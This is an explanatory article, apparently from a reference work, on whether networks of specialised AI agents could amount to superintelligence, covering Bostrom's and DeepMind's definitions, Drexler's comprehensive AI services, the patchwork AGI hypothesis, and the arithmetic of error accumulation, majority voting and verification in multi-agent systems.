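# Whether networks of specialised AI systems could amount to superintelligence, and the privacy and alignment problems they raise

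## What specialised systems, networks and superintelligence are

A network of artificial intelligence (AI) systems is a set of programs that exchange tasks, data or results. The programs may belong to one company or to many, and each may be good at only a few things. Some researchers think that enough limited systems, linked well enough, could match or exceed a single machine far more intelligent than any person, and that this could happen without anyone planning it. The main doubt is whether the gains from joining systems outweigh the difficulty of coordinating them.

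Networks also raise two practical problems, alignment and privacy. An AI system is aligned when it pursues what the people it serves or affects want. Most methods for aligning AI work on one system at a time, so a network may still cause harm even if each member behaves well. Privacy is a problem because personal data given to one member can spread to others and be combined with more data there, and no single party controls every place it ends up.

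Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as "superintelligence". Writers use the word for several thresholds, only one of which an ordinary corporation meets.

### Systems, agents and the links between them

A specialised (or narrow) system performs well on a limited range of tasks and poorly or not at all outside it. The usual examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. A general system, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a single system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold for AGI at the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. It describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Today's large language models therefore fit neither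 category well, because they can do far more kinds of task than AlphaGo but perform unevenly across them.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling a tool or sending a message, to complete a task. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most agents consist of a model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding code that determines when to call the model, with which tools and in what order. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that scaffolding that suits one domain can make an agent worse at others. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore specialise in different domains.

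An orchestrator is the member of a network that splits a task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends using the figures and the market context, and Agent A writes the summary. They say that none of the four could have produced the report alone. The example shows how a network can divide a task, but not that the task needs a network, since one present-day agent with a search tool, a document reader and a code interpreter could attempt all four steps.

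Members of a network need a common format for requests and replies. Without one, developers must write a separate connector for every pairing, so 20 applications and 50 data sources could need 1,000 connectors. A shared standard needs 70 implementations, one for each application and source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for two-way connections between AI tools and data sources, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A developer exposes data through an MCP "server", and an AI application connects to it as a "client". The December 2025 text of *Distributional AGI Safety* wrongly expands the initials as "Message Passing Coordination" and lists MCP among the protocols by which agents talk to each other, though MCP mainly connects models to data and tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. One agent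 advertises what it can do, and another, possibly with a different owner, sends it a task.

Discovery matters as much as format, because an agent can't delegate to a member whose skills it can't find. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, the July 2026 version of the specification requires a standard method for discovering a server's capabilities.

### Four kinds of network

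Networks differ in who assigns tasks to their members. In a team like the one that wrote the financial report, one member, the orchestrator, assigns them. Such a team usually has a single owner, who can in principle read every message and switch the team off.

In a market, agents with different owners buy and sell services, and prices coordinate the work without a central orchestrator. An agent that lacks a skill could buy it from another. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to financial markets, where people act on private information and incentives, and prices aggregate what they know. They think a generally capable network could arise this way, and that people might not immediately recognise it.

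A third kind consists of many copies of one model. An operator can copy an AI system exactly, including its accumulated memory, and run as many instances as the hardware allows. Genewein and colleagues note that these instances can also communicate at very high bandwidth, so an AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee and do without layers of managers. However, copies may lack variety. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members with different specialities, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether copies with different instructions can reproduce the second benefit.

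The last kind mixes people and AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to supply what software lacks, such as legal standing, established trust or a physical body, perhaps without knowing what the wider network is doing. AI systems can also link people. Louis Rosenberg, founder of Unanimous AI, describes a test of this in VentureBeat. Researchers showed 240 people a photograph of a jar that held 659 gumballs. Individual guesses in a survey were off by 361 on average, and the mean of all the guesses was off by 163. The same people then discussed the question for four minutes in 47 small chat groups, each with an AI agent that relayed arguments from a neighbouring group. Their joint answer was off by 82. ChatGPT, given only the photograph, was off by 279.

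That is an improvement on a crowd average, but it comes from one photograph, and the participants had already thought about the question once. Rosenberg also has a commercial interest in the method. Estimating gumballs is a very narrow task, so the result is far from the "collective superintelligence" he hopes to build.

In practice the four kinds overlap. A company's orchestrated team may consist of copies of one model, buy services on a market and send difficult cases to a human employee.

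### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. Bostrom left open what it would consist of, and allowed for "an ensemble of networked computers".

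His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for a reading group on the book, compares this difference to the gap between people and other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Adding members or organising them better can improve it.

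The three forms are good at different things. Somebody who thinks at ten times normal speed can look up a fact about ten times faster, whereas ten ordinary people searching together will find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom uses "direct reach" for the tasks a system can do as it is, and "indirect reach" for those it could do by building other systems. He argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the other two. If he is right, a network that is superintelligent only in the collective sense can't be dismissed as a lesser kind, though his argument is about what the network could eventually build, not what it could do at first.

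Bostrom measures speed and quality superintelligence against a human mind, but he measures collective superintelligence against the best collectives of the early twenty-first century. The term therefore sets a much higher bar for a group than for an individual. The bar for a group also depends on the date chosen for comparison, and Bostrom grants that present-day humanity might look close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

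### The stricter definition of 2026

Genewein and colleagues address this by applying one high standard to everything. They define an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, which for 20,000 experts amounts to 200,000 years of labour. The ASI must reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less.

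The experts in this comparison have only the technology and written knowledge of 2010. Better tools make people more capable, so without a fixed date, "human performance" would keep changing. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence themselves and give it the problem. Separately, the bar is set high to avoid having to say exactly where an individual ends and a collective begins, since a single ASI might consist of millions of instances.

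Behind the informal definition stands a formal one, the Legg-Hutter score, which measures an agent's average performance over all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, μ is a task, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect on that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. The sum runs over every computable task and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to guide intuition. Intelligence on this measure is a continuum, so any line between AGI and ASI is a matter of convention. The score depends only on the agent's behaviour, so a thousand linked programs that act as one agent would get the same score as a single program that behaves the same way.

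### A corporation, a stock market and a box of programs

A large corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could. Bostrom nevertheless ruled companies out as superintelligences in 1998, arguing that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, he wrote that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Under the 2014 book's definitions, a corporation is a collective intelligence but not a collective superintelligence, because corporations are part of the standard that a superintelligence has to beat. A corporation lacks the other two forms of superintelligence as well. As *are corporations superintelligent*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, observes, no number of employees will ever write an operating system in one minute. A corporation also fails to meet Google DeepMind's definition,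 almost automatically, because that definition uses an organisation of about that size as its yardstick.

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists markets among the ways groups can combine information from many individuals, and a share price may reflect facts that no one trader has. But a stock market only produces prices. It can't prove a theorem or plan a hospital, so it is better described as a specialised system, even though it has millions of members. The same could be true of a very large network of AI agents if it only traded.

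The hardest case is the box of programs, a collection of a thousand programs that are each superhuman in their own field but are never connected. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo because each is superhuman in a single domain, but the collection covers a thousand. It still falls outside Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, which requires the smaller intellects to interact. Interaction matters because no program in the box covers a problem that spans two fields, such as designing a drug and then the factory to make it, and a thousand fields make 499,500 pairs. A person could carry results from one program to the next, but that person would then be the orchestrator, and the programs would have become a mixed network. Alternatively, one could add a program that recognises which fields a problem involves and divides it accordingly. That program would need some grasp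 of all thousand fields, so it is doubtful whether it would still be a specialised system.

### Weyl's claim that superintelligence is already here

E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, rejects the high bar. In a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in November 2025, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He argued that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all qualify because they "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that he cited Japan's Kaizen system, in which factory workers received selected information about the whole production process and could then improve their own step. He sees AI as another way to extend such relationships among people, and thinks that engineers make it dangerous and less useful when they build it as something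 separate from people.

The criterion is too weak on its own, because four people carrying a piano downstairs would meet it: together they can do something that none of them can do alone. In the discussion after the talk, Weyl added that what matters is whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information with an internal logic. Institutions plausibly do this, some of them well. Even so, Weyl's test is whether a group can do something its members can't, while Bostrom's is whether it is better at practically everything. They could therefore agree on all the facts about corporations and still disagree about whether to call them superintelligent.

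On Weyl's usage, a group of limited members can be superintelligent, since every large company is an example, and a network of AI systems could qualify without being remarkable. Qualifying in this sense wouldn't show that the network could outdo companies, which the stricter definition requires. Weyl's usage does make the long experience of governing institutions, through company law, audits and elections, directly relevant to AI networks. It also creates a puzzle for those who expect a superintelligence to improve itself explosively, because institutions have existed for a long time and haven't done so. The best available answer is probably that the operator of an AI network can duplicate its best engineer overnight, which a firm can't do.

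### From Minsky to the patchwork hypothesis

The idea that intelligence might consist of many limited parts predates today's AI systems. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a human mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. In 2019, Ben Goertzel and Gabriel Axel Montes proposed a decentralised network in which AI programs with different owners trade services. In the same year, Eric Drexler published his model of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence belongs to a growing set of bounded services rather than to any one machine. Tomašev and colleagues cite both 2019 works in support of what they call patchwork AGI, the hypothesis that general capability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is itself general. Unlike Minsky's hypothetical components of a brain, these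 agents would descend from products that companies already sell.

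## The argument that a network of specialists could be superintelligent

Researchers have put forward several versions of this argument since 2019. Combined, they come down to four premises:

1. General work, meaning the full range of cognitive work that people do, divides into bounded tasks.
2. For each of these tasks, developers can build a specialist that performs at or above human level.
3. The network can find the right specialists, send them work and combine their results at a cost below the gain.
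4. The network can produce new specialists when new tasks come up.

If all four hold, the network as a whole is general although none of its members is, and it can become superintelligent.

Dividing the work more finely makes each specialist easier to build but leaves more to coordinate, so whatever makes premise 2 more plausible tends to make premise 3 less plausible. Finding where the balance lies is partly a mathematical problem and partly an experimental one. Without premise 4, the other three describe a system that covers every task people have thought of so far, which may be extremely useful but isn't obviously general.

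The premises also don't strictly establish the last step, from general to superintelligent. Human-level specialists who work well together make a good company, but Google DeepMind's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform an expert organisation of tens of thousands of people. A network could do that if its members were far better than people at their tasks, if it had vastly more members, or if it kept improving itself. Versions of the argument differ mostly in which of these conditions they rely on and in what the members can do at the start.

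### Services in place of agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest version of the argument. Drexler argues that companies develop AI as services, such as translation, image recognition and search, rather than as the single agent that earlier writers usually imagined, which pursues goals in the world and rewrites its own code. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Complex services use simpler ones, and coordinating other services is itself a service. As the range of services grows to include engineering design, scientific inquiry and long-term planning, development approaches what Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

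Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS is intended, by definition, to be effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. On his account, anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer something beyond CAIS has misunderstood the model or rejects it, perhaps as infeasible or incoherent. A finished CAIS is therefore general by definition, but the claim that developers could build one without first building a general agent still needs support.

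Drexler bases this claim on the automation of research and development. AI improves through many separate technical tasks, including designing training algorithms, constructing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. None of these tasks requires all-round competence. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate these too, and each automated task speeds up work on the rest. When Drexler wrote, programs had already found better architectures and training rules. People still had to define the space of options that such programs searched, and he expected this to require human insight "for some time to come".

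AI tools would help to build better AI tools, at a pace that he thinks has no obvious limit. This is how his network would go from general intelligence to superintelligence. The feedback loop runs through the whole development system, so no single program has to modify itself. But the argument assumes that AI can automate all human tasks, so it gives no reason to believe that AI will ever do the inventive part of research.

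Drexler also separates two meanings of "intelligence". We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert because she performs well. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems in her field. The two abilities usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They can pool data from many copies of a system, train an improved version centrally, and release a product that doesn't change until the next update.

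A network could then be general even if the members its users deal with never learn, because the learning happens in the services that develop them. Drexler's answer to the problem of new tasks is to describe general AI as an open-ended service that provides new services by developing new capabilities. The development service would itself have many parts. Some would interpret a client's request and ask for clarification, others would propose, build and test designs, and others would monitor and upgrade the finished product.

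Drexler expects specialists mainly because bodies of knowledge are loosely connected. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time, and there would be little benefit in merging the day-to-day work. He also cites a 2017 machine translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks began with identical architectures and came to specialise in different aspects of language during training, without being assigned specialities. The design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity.

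This is good evidence that dividing labour can be efficient, but weaker evidence for a network of separate products. The developers trained the manager and the specialists together on one task, as parts of one model, while agents from different companies don't get that joint training.

Drexler presents CAIS both as a description of how AI develops and as advice on how to develop it safely. He claims that advanced AI services can come before AGI agents. He still expects somebody to build such agents unless others actively prevent it, and he expects advanced services to make them easier to build.

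### Patchwork AGI

In Drexler's account the network grows out of research and development, while Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis in December 2025, see it growing out of a market. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect demand to produce a great many inexpensive, specialised agents, along with routers that pick an agent for each task. Progress would then consist largely of finding better ways to organise the agents. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs" in an economy rather than a particular machine.

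They add that if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still be slightly cheaper. This adds little to their argument, because a slight saving could easily be less than the cost of finding, checking and connecting a separate specialist.

A patchwork AGI would handle the whole range of human cognitive tasks the way the four agents handled the financial report. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of connection standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent may matter as much for this as progress in the agents themselves.

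How soon this happens would depend on the cost of putting agents to work in place of people. When businesses adopted electricity and information technology, they first had to reorganise and invest in supporting equipment, and measured productivity fell before it rose. If agents are similarly costly to integrate, the network will stay sparse. If common standards bring the cost close to zero, Tomašev and colleagues foresee "hyper-adoption", in which the network grows more complex too quickly for safeguards to keep up.

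General capability might build up slowly as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. Suppose the network already has every skill it needs, but a typical task requires ten correct hand-offs and the orchestrator gets each one right 80% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the network completes about 11% of tasks. With an orchestrator that is right 98% of the time, it completes about 82%. These numbers are only an illustration, but tests of individual agents could miss such a change because none of the specialists has improved.

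Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise a patchwork AGI by checking whether groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of cognitive domains. They would also track how fast new collaborations produce new kinds of capability, and watch for stable, tightly connected clusters of agents. They accept that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives.

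In the December 2025 text, Tomašev and colleagues allowed the network to include people as unwitting components. In the current, more cautious version, they grant that human participation arguably trivialises the hypothesis, since a system with a person in it may reach AGI easily. They therefore require the agents to set the objectives and coordinate the work themselves, and to give people only narrow expert tasks or physical ones. Even then, a network that includes people would count as a patchwork AGI only "in a weaker sense".

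That restriction is sensible but would be hard to apply. A notary who stamps a document for an unknown client is doing a narrow task, but we have notaries partly because they may notice something odd and refuse, which takes general judgement.

The idea had already appeared outside AI research, in *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. Gharbawi argues there that agents with narrow skills might collectively produce general intelligence. He compares them to ants, which build and navigate together without central direction, and to neurons, none of which is intelligent on its own. He concedes that existing AI examples, such as systems that coordinate traffic signals, lack the agency that general intelligence needs.

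The brain is the most helpful of these comparisons because it shows that parts without general intelligence can form a whole that has it. It doesn't show that a market can do the same, because neurons develop together and adjust to each other throughout life, whereas agents in a market adjust mostly through prices and their developers' choices.

### Collectives of general systems

In the Google DeepMind report of June 2026, Genewein and colleagues describe collectives of AI systems as one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that speeds up AI research. They ask what could happen after AGI, so the members of their collective are already general, and they form organisations much as people do.

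Division of labour would let such a collective get around the limits of a single system, such as how much text a model can process at once. Genewein and colleagues suggest that capability might grow in proportion to the collective's size and speed, or faster, and they point to early research on "multi-agent scaling laws". They also say that emergence in such systems is poorly understood.

Genewein and colleagues use similar language but make a different claim. Drexler, like Tomašev and colleagues, has to explain how generality arises from systems that are not general, while Genewein and colleagues assume general systems and only have to explain how a large group of them could do much better than one. Premise 4 then needs little further argument, because a member as capable as a person can learn an unfamiliar task or build a specialist for it.

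Human organisations also support the second claim much better than the first. A research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone, but each of them is a general intelligence. A chemist can read a contract, explain her results to an engineer and realise that a colleague has misunderstood the question. The success of such institutes is therefore little evidence of what a group could achieve if its members could do nothing outside their speciality. One could believe both claims, and expect specialists to produce the first AGI and collectives of AGIs to go further, but the first claim would still need separate evidence.

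Genewein and colleagues also describe how a collective could keep improving through what they call cooperative recursive self-improvement. They distinguish this from improvement through better code and hardware designs, which they compare to genetic evolution, and from the accumulation of reusable tools, papers and data, which they compare to culture. In cooperative self-improvement, members specialise and so need fewer resources for the same work. The collective uses the saved resources to add members. A larger collective can support specialities that would not have been worthwhile before, which save more resources. Their example is Einstein, who couldn't have worked out general relativity while farming or hunting for his food, even with every relevant book to hand.

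Adding agents on a fixed budget eventually creates more communication than useful work. Reinvestment could let the network grow past that point, but only while each round of specialisation saves more resources than the extra coordination uses. Premise 3 therefore has to hold at every new size.

Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because the "specialists" are frequently general models with different instructions. The gains tend to come from working in parallel. If that continues, specialisation will free few resources to reinvest. They say there are arguments for both a major and a minor role for specialisation, and they leave the question open.

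### Intelligence as a social process

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue more broadly that the picture of superintelligence as a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong, because intelligence has always come from interaction between different perspectives. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", through billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents. Many participants would be "centaurs", combinations of people and AI systems in which one person might direct many agents or one agent might serve many people.

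Part of their evidence comes from individual reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans and colleagues report that these steps resemble a debate between different perspectives that question and check one another. When the researchers amplified this pattern, they found that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. They also report that base models become more conversational when rewarded only for accurate answers.

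The rest of the evidence is historical. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language allowed knowledge to accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any one person could. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy, and they consider the system functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

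They expect AI agents to continue this history. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, assign parts of the problem to the copies and merge the results. A copy that got stuck could start its own group, and each group would dissolve when it finished. This is an attractive way to coordinate agents, because the organisation would grow only where a task needed it. But the first agent must already be capable enough to see how to divide its problem.

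Neither kind of evidence gives much support to the idea that a network of narrow specialists could be superintelligent. In the reasoning models, a single set of weights produces every side of the debate, which if anything suggests that one general model can get some of the benefits of a group by itself. The historical groups consisted of people or other animals with broad abilities. History may also be a poor guide to AI, because people had to form groups to think on a larger scale when nobody could enlarge a brain or merge two of them, but developers can make a model larger. Evans and colleagues make a good case that collectives are one way to greater intelligence, but they don't rule out the single powerful system that they say may never exist.

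They also say that the intelligence explosion is, in a real sense, already here. They cite Glen Weyl, who holds a similar view and counts corporations and democracies as superintelligent. The claim is easier to accept if "superintelligence" is used in his sense rather than Bostrom's or Google DeepMind's.

### Tasks that nobody listed

The most serious conceptual objection to the argument is that a network could cover a list of tasks, however long, without being able to handle a new one. It might translate, diagnose diseases and prove theorems better than anyone, yet fail at the first request its developers hadn't foreseen. A competent person can usually do something sensible with an unforeseen request. If generality means this ability, premises 1 to 3 could all be true of a network that isn't general.

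Patchwork AGI only partly explains how a network of specialists could handle unfamiliar tasks. Agents can restate an unfamiliar task or break it into familiar ones, and a market will reward developers who build whatever specialists are missing. But somebody has to see how to restate the task, and if people build the missing specialists, the network still depends on people for its generality. The proposed test for a patchwork AGI has a similar weakness, because a network could solve a broad range of tasks that no single member can, even if it had met all of them before. Tracking how quickly new capabilities appear would come closer to testing whether the network can handle new tasks.

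Drexler's answer is more developed. He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of it, like a tile on a floor. Developers could build this picture into a working system by representing every task and every service as a vector, a long list of numbers, and measuring how well they match with the cosine similarity:

s(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

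Here t is the vector for the task and v the vector for a service. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and is usually close to 0 for random vectors with many dimensions. The network would send the task to the service with the highest score. Existing algorithms are fast enough for this. Drexler cites one that finds the hundred nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

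A new task may fall into a gap between the tiles. The network would then call on a metalearning system, which can quickly produce a specialist for an unfamiliar task. This system amounts to a much larger tile, but the first client has to pay for the data and computing power and wait for the training to finish. The next fallback is full research and development services, which can try out different architectures, training methods and data sets. These services cover even more tasks but cost more.

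Suppose a forestry agency wants to use aerial photographs to detect damage by a newly arrived beetle. No existing service does this, but many classify images. Given a few hundred labelled photographs, the network could probably train a new specialist within hours, so Drexler's answer works in this case. Now suppose the agency asks why the forest is dying. The cause might be a fungus, drought, several things at once or something that nobody has described. There are no labelled answers to learn from, and somebody has to decide what to measure and what would count as an explanation.

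The network might not detect that the second task is new. It would learn its map of tasks from past ones, so it could place the question close to an existing service for diagnosing plant diseases. That service would name a disease, and nothing would trigger the network to develop anything new.

Two of the bottlenecks that Genewein and colleagues list for the transition to superintelligence also apply here. One is evaluation. Nobody knows how to get fast, reliable feedback on general intelligence above the human level, and they think self-improvement could stall without it. A development service has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it can't train a specialist without some measure of success. The other is what they call the abstraction barrier. Current systems learn mainly from concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues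 suggest that a collective could go far beyond AGI even if its members had this limitation. It could certainly do far more with existing concepts, but it is hard to see why adding members with the same limitation would remove it.

Drexler could reply that choosing a measure of success is one more task, and that other services can help with it by questioning the client, proposing options and criticising them. He expects clients and users to take part in development anyway. But if people supply the general judgement this task needs, the network isn't general by itself. If the services supply it, some part of the development system can work out how to approach almost any unfamiliar problem, which is very close to what most people mean by a general system. This wouldn't trouble Drexler much, since his main target is the assumption that general intelligence has to belong to a single agent with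 its own goals. His reply does undermine that assumption, but it doesn't show that narrow parts are enough.

The best argument for a network of specialists rests on his distinction between learning and competence. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. It contains no knowledge of any subject, yet developers have used it to train both translators and Go players. So a network may be able to learn new things even if none of its members understands them beforehand, though this would take data, computing power and time.

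Such a network would have what Bostrom calls indirect reach over a great many tasks, but direct reach only over those for which it already had a specialist. How much this matters depends on how long it would take to develop a missing specialist. Google DeepMind's definition allows a superintelligence at most one year for a problem that would take experts ten. A network that needed a few weeks for each new specialist might still qualify, but not one that needed several years or had to wait for a person to define success.

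## What dividing a problem and combining answers can gain

Even with a good specialist for every task, a network benefits only if dividing a problem, passing the parts around and combining the answers gains more than it loses. This is premise 3, and part of it is arithmetic. The network should be compared with its best member working alone, because if it only beats its average member, there is no reason to use it instead of the best one. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts this standard and adds that n agents that never read each other's output are equivalent to n separate agents.

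### How errors build up

Suppose a task takes s steps, each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The whole task then succeeds with probability

P = p^s

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. It completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on the longer task to about 37%.

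Specialists can raise the chance of getting each step right, but every hand-off between them is another step that can fail. A single agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time. Suppose specialists raise the rate to 99% per step, with nine hand-offs between them. If each hand-off works 98% of the time, the network completes the task about 75% of the time. If each works 95% of the time, the network completes it about 57% of the time, which is worse than the single agent.

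Repeated delegation adds places for errors. Suppose an agent splits its job into three, the agents below it do the same, and this continues through four levels. This produces 81 small jobs and 40 points where an agent must combine results. If each of these 121 steps is 99% reliable, the final answer is right only about 30% of the time. Aksu (2026) derives a general formula for such trees in *Odds Law*.

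Errors at different steps of a chain need not be independent, and correlation between them can make the chain more reliable. Aksu shows that if all the errors fall on the same few attempts, a chain can be as reliable as its weakest step, so 100 steps at 99% each could succeed 99% of the time. When members vote, however, shared errors make the result less reliable.

### Voting and the limit on its accuracy

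A network can reduce errors by giving the same step to several members and taking the majority answer. If three members are each correct 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are correct 72.9% of the time and exactly two are correct 24.3% of the time. The majority is therefore correct 97.2% of the time, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785. For an odd number n of voters, the majority is right with probability

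P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The theorem has strict conditions: the question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every voter is independent and has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, P approaches 0, so a larger group is more reliably wrong. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, connect this to a 1990 result in machine learning, which showed how to turn a weak learning algorithm into one of arbitrarily high accuracy.

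Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that on a fraction c of questions all voters give the same answer, which is right with probability p, and that on the rest they vote independently. The probability that the majority is wrong is then

E(n) = c(1 − p) + (1 − c) · e(n)

where e(n) is the error of n independent voters. Adding voters drives e(n) towards zero but leaves c(1 − p) unchanged. With c = 0.5 and p = 0.9, one voter is wrong 10% of the time, three are wrong 6.4% of the time, and no number of voters can get below 5%.

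In Aksu's more general account, voting has an error floor when some circumstances push the typical member's accuracy below one half, because the majority then converges on the wrong answer. If a difficult question only reduces accuracy from 90% to 60%, a large enough group still gets it right. Aksu also calculates an effective group size, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between members' errors. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share in a group of 1,000 fluctuates as much as it would with about ten independent voters.

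How high the floor is depends on how members come to share errors as well as on how often they do. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a model in which a hidden factor, such as how misleading a question is, shifts every member's chance of error at once. Its floor is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation that the hidden factor produces in the members' underlying scores. For p = 0.9, this comes to about 3.5% when ρ is 0.5, but only about 0.003% when ρ is 0.1. A floor exists for any positive correlation, but it can be too low to matter. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a similar model to votes from 28 language models. The fitted model can then determine how many votes to require when wrongly accepting an answer costs more, or less, than wrongly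 rejecting it.

AI systems often share errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that were each right between 84.7% and 86.7% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 87.7% of the time. All three classifiers used the same underlying model. A vote can also do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models together scored 84.3%, while the best one alone scored 90.5%.

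Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. This will make very large groups of voting agents affordable, but it won't lower the error rate that remains however many agents vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) therefore proposes examining the agents' reasoning instead of only counting their answers.

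Checking can also be far more efficient than voting. Suppose a solver is right 55% of the time, and a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 80/20, or 4. The first raises the probability from 55% to 83%, and five raise it above 99.9%. Aksu estimates that this takes a few dozen calls to the solver and checkers, including retries after rejections, whereas voting needs about 1,400 votes under the standard bound. The checks have to use different evidence, however, because a second checker that looks for the same mistakes in the same way adds very little.

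### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the best demonstration of what division and voting can do together. It tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

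MAKER gives each move to a new agent. The agent receives the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the position that results. For every move the system keeps asking for answers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). Over s moves, the probability of a perfect solution is

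P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. For a 95% chance of success at this error rate, a million moves need a lead of four and a billion need a lead of six. The total number of calls for s moves therefore grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of moves. If each agent made m moves instead of one, the number of calls would grow exponentially with m, because an agent is much less likely to get every move right in a long answer.

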